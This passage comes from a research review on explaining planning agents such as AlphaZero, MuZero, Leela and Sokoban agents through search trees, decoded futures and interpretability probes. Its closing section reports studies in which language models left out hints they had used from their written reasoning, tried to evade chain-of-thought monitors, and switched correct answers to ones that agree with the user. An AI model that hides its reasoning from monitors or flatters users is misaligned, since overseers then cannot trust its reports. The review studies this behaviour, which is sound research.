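Khanna and colleagues gave every group a tree, so their experiment measures the value of a procedure for people who already have a tree. Dodge and colleagues varied the tree but gave everyone the procedure, and they didn't score how many known errors each student found. Neither study can therefore show how many more errors people find because they can see the rejected alternatives. To measure this, researchers would have to combine the two designs and give some people the second study's errors with only the chosen line to inspect.

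The errors may also have been unusually easy to judge. A person needs no skill at Tug of War to know that a destroyed base can't win, or that soldiers don't appear from nowhere. AlphaZero's trees contain wrong values but no impossible positions. A person may have to be a very strong player to find a wrong value, or notice that two similar positions have very different values. With MuZero, people would first need a reliable decoder.

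Other laboratories don't seem to have repeated either experiment with a planning agent. The Oregon State group used the procedure again in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), where ten people ranked six agents that played a generalised form of tic-tac-toe. Those agents choose moves directly from a network's estimates, without building a search tree. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a tool that combines a video replay with a language model that answers questions. In its example, a person asks why an AI teammate kept chopping wood when the team had enough. The teammate follows a fixed decision tree, so it has no imagined alternatives to inspect.

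The user studies of COViz and Singh and colleagues' reverse world model also involve agents that don't search when they act. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) proposes a more demanding standard than most of this work uses, since a person can find an error without knowing how to fix it.

In *ACTER* (2024), a study using a simulated highway, participants saw car crashes with an explanation of which earlier action the agent could have changed. One group also saw which alternative action would have prevented the crash. Participants then diagnosed new crashes without any explanation. Those who had seen the alternatives identified the correct action in 42.59% of cases, compared with 42.22% for the others, but were significantly more confident. The alternatives came from an explanation method, not from the agent's own search. Still, the result is a reason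 to measure accuracy and confidence separately, because someone who tests a tree display only by asking users whether it helped could easily mistake their confidence for understanding.

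## How much of the deliberation does a tree recover, compared with one imagined future?

A display can help people find errors and still leave out most of what the agent computed. To compare a search tree with a rendered future, it helps to list what there is to recover. The deliberation behind a single action has five parts:

- the options that the agent considered;
- the results it predicted for them;
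- its evaluations of those results;
- the rule that picked one action;
- the computation inside the networks that produced the priors, predictions and values.

The table scores four displays on each part. The full tree contains every node with its statistics, plus the priors of unexpanded actions. The trimmed tree keeps only the leading branches, as most existing tools do. The sampled candidates come from a planner like PlaNet.

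| Part of the deliberation | Full tree | Trimmed tree | Sampled candidates | One rendered future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options considered | all | the top few | all, if the log covers every round | one |
| Predicted results | all, as boards or vectors | some | all, usually as vectors | one, as pictures |
| Evaluations | all | some | one score per candidate | none |
| Rule that picked the action | a reader can check it | a reader can check it in part | a reader can check it | a reader can't check it |
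| Computation inside the networks | outputs only | some outputs | outputs only | one decoded output |

A rendered future's only advantage over a tree is its pictures. A tool can add pictures to a tree too, although for MuZero they contain the decoder's errors.

No display includes the program's rule for choosing a move. A reader can't tell from a tree of numbers whether the program plays the most visited move, the one with the highest score, or one drawn at random in proportion to the visits. The reader has to get the rule from the program's documentation and can then check it against the numbers.

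The last row is poor for every display, which matters most when the networks had largely settled the choice before the search began.

### One final state out of 3,000

A simple way to compare a tree with one imagined future is to count states. The StarCraft agent that Lam and colleagues built considers 20 purchases against 10 enemy replies in the first round and 5 against 3 in the second, so its search ends in 3,000 final states. A rendered future would show one of these and the one intermediate state leading to it.

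The film shows one of 3,000 final states, but that fraction doesn't measure how much of the agent's reasoning the film recovers. If the designers let the search consider 40 purchases instead of 20, there would be 6,000 final states and the film's share would halve, even if none of the extra purchases came close to the best one. Many final states also differ by only one building.

Because this agent chooses by minimax, a reader can work out how many of the 3,000 values are enough to settle its choice. Suppose the chosen purchase is worth 0.70 in the worst case. Confirming that it guarantees 0.70 means checking all 10 enemy replies. For each reply, one follow-up purchase is enough if it holds up against all 3 enemy answers, so the check covers 10 × 1 × 3, or 30 final states.

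Confirming that a rejected purchase is worth no more than 0.70 takes less work, because the reader needs only one strong enemy reply. The reader then checks all 5 follow-ups to that reply, with one enemy answer to each. That makes 5 final states per purchase, or 95 for the 19 rejected purchases.

So 125 final states settle the choice, and the other 2,875 could have any values without changing it. A tree trimmed to those 125 states would fully justify the purchase, while a much larger tree that omitted some of them might not. The rendered future shows only one of the 125, so it can't show that the enemy has no stronger reply or that the other 19 purchases are worse.

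Lam and colleagues call their full tree a "sound certificate of the decision". The tree does show that the purchase follows from the final values, but not that those values are right or that the ranking network picked the right 20 purchases to consider. AlphaZero's choice usually has no such short proof, because it depends on averages over all the evaluations in a branch.

### Testing what a display recovers

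Three questions come closer to measuring the agent's reasons than counting states does. Can someone recompute the choice from the display? Does changing a displayed value change the choice? Would the agent have chosen the same action without searching?

A script can test whether the action can be recomputed from the display's contents alone. The StarCraft agent's full tree passes, since minimax needs only the final values and the structure of the tree. For AlphaZero, picking the move with the most visits would be too easy a test, because the visit counts are themselves a result of the search. A stricter test reruns the selection rule with the stored priors and network evaluations. The tree contains every evaluation that the original search used, so the script should reproduce the visit counts without the network, provided it also has the program's settings, any random noise at the root, and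 the order in which parallel threads finished.

A trimmed tree fails the stricter version of the test, and a rendered future fails both versions. A rendering of the game after AlphaZero pushes the pawn to d5 would look the same even if the program had chosen d5 at random, or if d5 were the worst move it had tried.

To find out whether changing a value would change the action, someone can edit the value, rerun the rest of the computation and look at the action. In a branch with 1,000 visits, changing one evaluation from 0 to 1 moves the average by only 0.001, so most single edits to a large tree don't change the action. Editing a group of values, such as those for every position after one particular reply, is more informative. If the agent switches to a rejected move only when the reply Nf6 is made harmless, then Nf6 is a large part of why it rejected that move.

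Some parts of a display fail this test. Editing MuZero's decoded pictures would never change the action, whereas editing Pandya's predicted block positions could.

Comparing the action taken with the action that had the highest prior is enough to tell whether the agent would have acted the same way without search. A full tree already contains the priors, so a tool could show this comparison next to every decision. If the two actions match, the tree accurately records a computation that didn't change the action. A single match means little, because the search might still have changed the action if it had found a problem. Over many decisions, the share of actions that search changed indicates how much of the agent's behaviour its trees can explain.

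### How much search adds when the agent acts

Search made AlphaGo Zero, the direct predecessor of AlphaZero and the strongest Go program of its time, much stronger. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports a rating of 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 for the network alone. A 400-point Elo lead means an expected score of about 10 to 1, so at face value the network alone would win roughly one game in 200,000 against the full program. The network alone was still about as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui, which was rated 3,144.

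In many other tasks search added far less. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained MuZero on eight tasks: 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, two Atari games, a small maze game called Minipacman, and three tasks that involved moving a simulated body. MuZero uses search to compute what its policy should learn, and to choose actions both during and after training. The researchers turned these three uses on and off separately and scored each version on a scale where 0% is an untrained policy and 100% is the full MuZero.

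| Use of search | Median score |
|---|---|
| One step of look-ahead for learning, none for acting | 46.7% |
| Full search for learning only | 68.5% |
| One step for learning, full search to act during training | 66.7% |
| Full search for both during training | 90.3% |
| Full search during training and afterwards | 100% |

Searching after training therefore added about a tenth of the score. Only 9×9 Go and Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, gained a lot from it. In the other six tasks, a tree from the moment of choice would mostly show a preference the policy had already learned. Trees from training could explain more about such an agent, because the policy learned its preferences from them.

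The scores don't show how often search changed the action. Two agents can earn the same reward with different actions, or they can act differently only in rare situations that matter a lot.

Hamrick and colleagues also tested larger searches on the seven tasks other than Go. With 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the normal search, possibly because errors in the learned model built up. This fits the difference between board games and Atari games that Guei and colleagues later found.

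Another of the experiments gives reason for caution when reading values off a tree. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which expands every action in turn regardless of its prior, and had the agent take the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed, even when the next states came from the real game instead of the learned model. In Sokoban, with five simulations, enough to examine each of the five actions once, the agent did much worse than when it followed its policy without search.

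The researchers think the value network makes larger errors for actions the policy rarely takes. In MuZero's world model, He and colleagues found a similar weakness. The predicted states in the researchers' own study were exact, as they are in AlphaZero, so AlphaZero's trees could have the problem too. Someone who searches a tree for a neglected action with a higher value than the chosen one may well find one, but that value may be wrong.

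Networks that play without search have become much stronger since then. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined a Leela policy network that is rated above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess when it plays without search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports lower ratings for essentially the same network, between about 2,100 and 2,300, in games with some random variation in the opening. Even at the lower ratings, a network that plays this well without a search tree must do a good deal of computation that no tree would show.

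### Look-ahead inside the policy network

Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether the Leela network anticipates future moves or only recognises promising patterns in the present position. One of their puzzles has a single winning move, a knight sacrifice on g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should contain some information about the rook move before it outputs the knight move.

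The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can look for information about h4 in the vector for h4. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't.

Their main method is *activation patching*. They ran the network on a puzzle and then on a slightly altered position, for example with one piece added, that made the solution weaker. They copied the vector for one square from the second run into the first and measured how much the probability of the correct move fell. When they copied the square where the player's *second* move would land, h4 in the example, the average effect in layer 10 would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the most sensitive unrelated square would reduce it only to about 37%.

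The researchers also found a part of the network that often passes information from the landing square of the second move to that of the first. They removed that one connection, out of about 1.5 million of its kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was large enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. They then trained a *probe*, a small model that reads specific information from the network's vectors, to identify the player's second move. It was 92% accurate, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

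In these puzzles, the prior of the knight move depends partly on a rook move that the network anticipates. A search tree would record all of that as a single number at the root. The result covers only difficult puzzles that have one clear solution and that the network gets right. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play, the question that matters most for rejected alternatives.

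In a later study of Leela, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and presents evidence that it considers several sequences of moves rather than only one. How far it looks ahead depends strongly on the position.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) follows the computation for individual candidate moves in a newer Leela network. The researchers approximated the network's layers with simpler components, only a few of which are active at a time. Three chess players rated these components and the network's original neurons from 1 to 5 on how consistently each responded to the same kind of thing. The components averaged about 4 and the neurons about 2. To find the components behind a particular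 move, the researchers switched components off and measured how the move's probability changed.

In one position, White can checkmate in one move by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture with check and 26.1% for a different queen capture. Lin and colleagues traced a pathway for each of the three moves. They conclude from this and other positions that such pathways run largely in parallel, so the network seems to process several candidate moves at once. They attribute the checkmate's low probability to the network giving too much weight to defence connected with the pawn on g2.

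A search would find the checkmate almost at once, and its tree would show the three priors. The tree would contain nothing about the g2 pawn, the best available explanation of why the checkmate didn't rank first. But the pathways took a lot of work to build and interpret, and they describe an approximation of the network.

### Moves that the network found and then dropped

A low prior can also hide a rejection made inside the network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reads out a ranking of the moves after every layer of the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. In 8,648 puzzles, which the paper calls "forgotten puzzles", the ranking at some intermediate layer already leads to the correct solution, but the final output ranks another move higher.

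In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution is a sacrifice, and the move that replaces it is usually a quiet one. Look-ahead still seems to work in these puzzles, since a probe can read the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, but the late layers favour safer play. Weakening this tendency by adjusting the network's internal vectors led it to solve 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles tested.

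The network's value estimate disagrees with its policy in nearly all of these cases. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the position after the correct move has a higher value than the position after the move that the policy prefers. A search can therefore correct the policy, provided that it visits the correct move. The researchers ran Leela with different limits on the number of positions it could examine:

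| Positions examined | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles solved | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |

With a limit of one position, Leela plays the network's top move, so the 0% follows from how the researchers selected the puzzles. They ran the same test on 23,601 puzzles that the network solves by itself, and Leela plays the correct move almost every time, whatever the limit.

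These two sets of puzzles show why an average like the one for MuZero's eight tasks can mislead. In the forgotten puzzles, the tree contains the reason the search chose a different move from the network's first choice, while in the others the search only confirms that choice. The two kinds of tree could look very similar, so marking the move with the highest prior would let the viewer tell them apart.

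If the search is too short, as it was for 46.3% of the forgotten puzzles when it covered eight positions, the tree will show the solution with too low a prior or too few visits. The viewer will probably conclude that the network never rated the move highly, although an earlier layer had ranked it first. If no simulation had tried the move, it would still be accurate to say "the search has no value for this move", but "the agent never considered this move" could be false.

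### Plans in an agent without a world model

The strongest evidence of this kind comes from an agent with no search and no separate world model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned to play Sokoban by trial and error. The player must push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid and can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's memory has three layers, each with a vector of 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and the network updates it three times before each move.

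The researchers trained simple probes to predict, from a square's vector, the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. They drew these predictions as arrows on the grid. The arrows often form connected routes from the boxes to the targets before the agent has followed them.

In some examples, the arrows first follow a short route that turns out to be blocked and then switch to a longer one. The drawing therefore shows a rejected alternative even though the agent doesn't build a search tree. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the arrows became more accurate during the wait, as we would expect if the agent was still improving its plan.

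Bush and colleagues also tested whether changing the agent's plan changes what it does. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. Then they adjusted the agent's memory to represent the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. They repeated this in each of the three layers.

| Route to change | Agent took the long route | Same test with random adjustments |
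|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The arrows thus pass a test that MuZero's decoded pictures fail, because they show something that the agent uses.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports reading the plan of a separately trained agent of the same type without a probe. Each of the agent's layers has 32 *channels*, which are grids with one number per square. Of the 96 channels in total, 59 hold routes. A high number at a square in one of these 59 means that a box or the agent will move in that channel's direction when it reaches the square.

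Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To control for the number of channels, the researchers also erased a random 37 of the 59, which still lowered it by 41.3%.

The study also explains how the network rejects a route. The network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, one square at a time. An obstacle produces negative numbers, which spread back along the route and erase its last few steps so that another route can develop. Where two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. "That route ran into a wall" could therefore accurately explain why the agent rejected a route, even though it never built a tree or stored a separate value for the route.

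Taufeeque and colleagues used the same knowledge to change what the agent can do. They made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, and the agent, trained on 10×10 grids, then solved a level on a 40×40 grid. Their main findings also held in four other trained networks.

Sokoban is unusually convenient for this work, because the agent's memory has the same layout as the game and a move affects only nearby squares. Neither study included an agent like Dreamer, so this evidence doesn't show whether Dreamer's policy contains similar plans. The possibility that it might is still a reason to word explanations carefully. Dreamer's design supports saying "The agent did not use its world model to choose this action", but not "The agent predicted no outcomes before it acted", which is a claim about the whole network.

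### Learning from the inferior line

Researchers have compared branches of a search tree to teach people something they could not have learned from the chosen line alone. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, wanted to find chess ideas that AlphaZero uses but strong human players don't know. For each position, they took the line that AlphaZero's search preferred and an inferior line from the same search. They then looked for a pattern in the network's internal vectors that was stronger all along the preferred line than along the inferior one.

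Many such patterns would be useless or already familiar to people, so the researchers kept only those that helped a weaker version of AlphaZero find the stronger version's moves and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

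A single imagined future would have shown the researchers only the preferred line. Many features of that line would also have been present in the inferior one, and having the rejected line let the researchers filter them out. The tree alone wasn't enough, because the concepts came from the network's vectors. The researchers used the tree to choose which positions to compare, which suggests that it is most useful together with a study of the network's internals.

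### Trees and written chains of thought

Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer also seem to show rejected alternatives, for example when a model proposes a method and then drops it for another. A search tree, however, records the search and the numbers the program used to choose, whereas a chain of thought is text that the model produced. The text can influence the answer, since the model reads it as it continues, but the reasons in it need not be the ones that determined the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions. In the cases where the model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, found that models have much more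 trouble hiding their reasoning when a task is too hard to solve without writing it out. The models in both studies have since been replaced by newer ones, so the exact figures may no longer apply. Internal overrides occur in language models too. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* cites work from 2026 in which a late layer replaces a correct answer with one that agrees with the user. The editing test for trees also works on written reasoning. If someone deletes or alters a step and lets the model continue from there, and the answer never changes, it probably didn't depend on that step.
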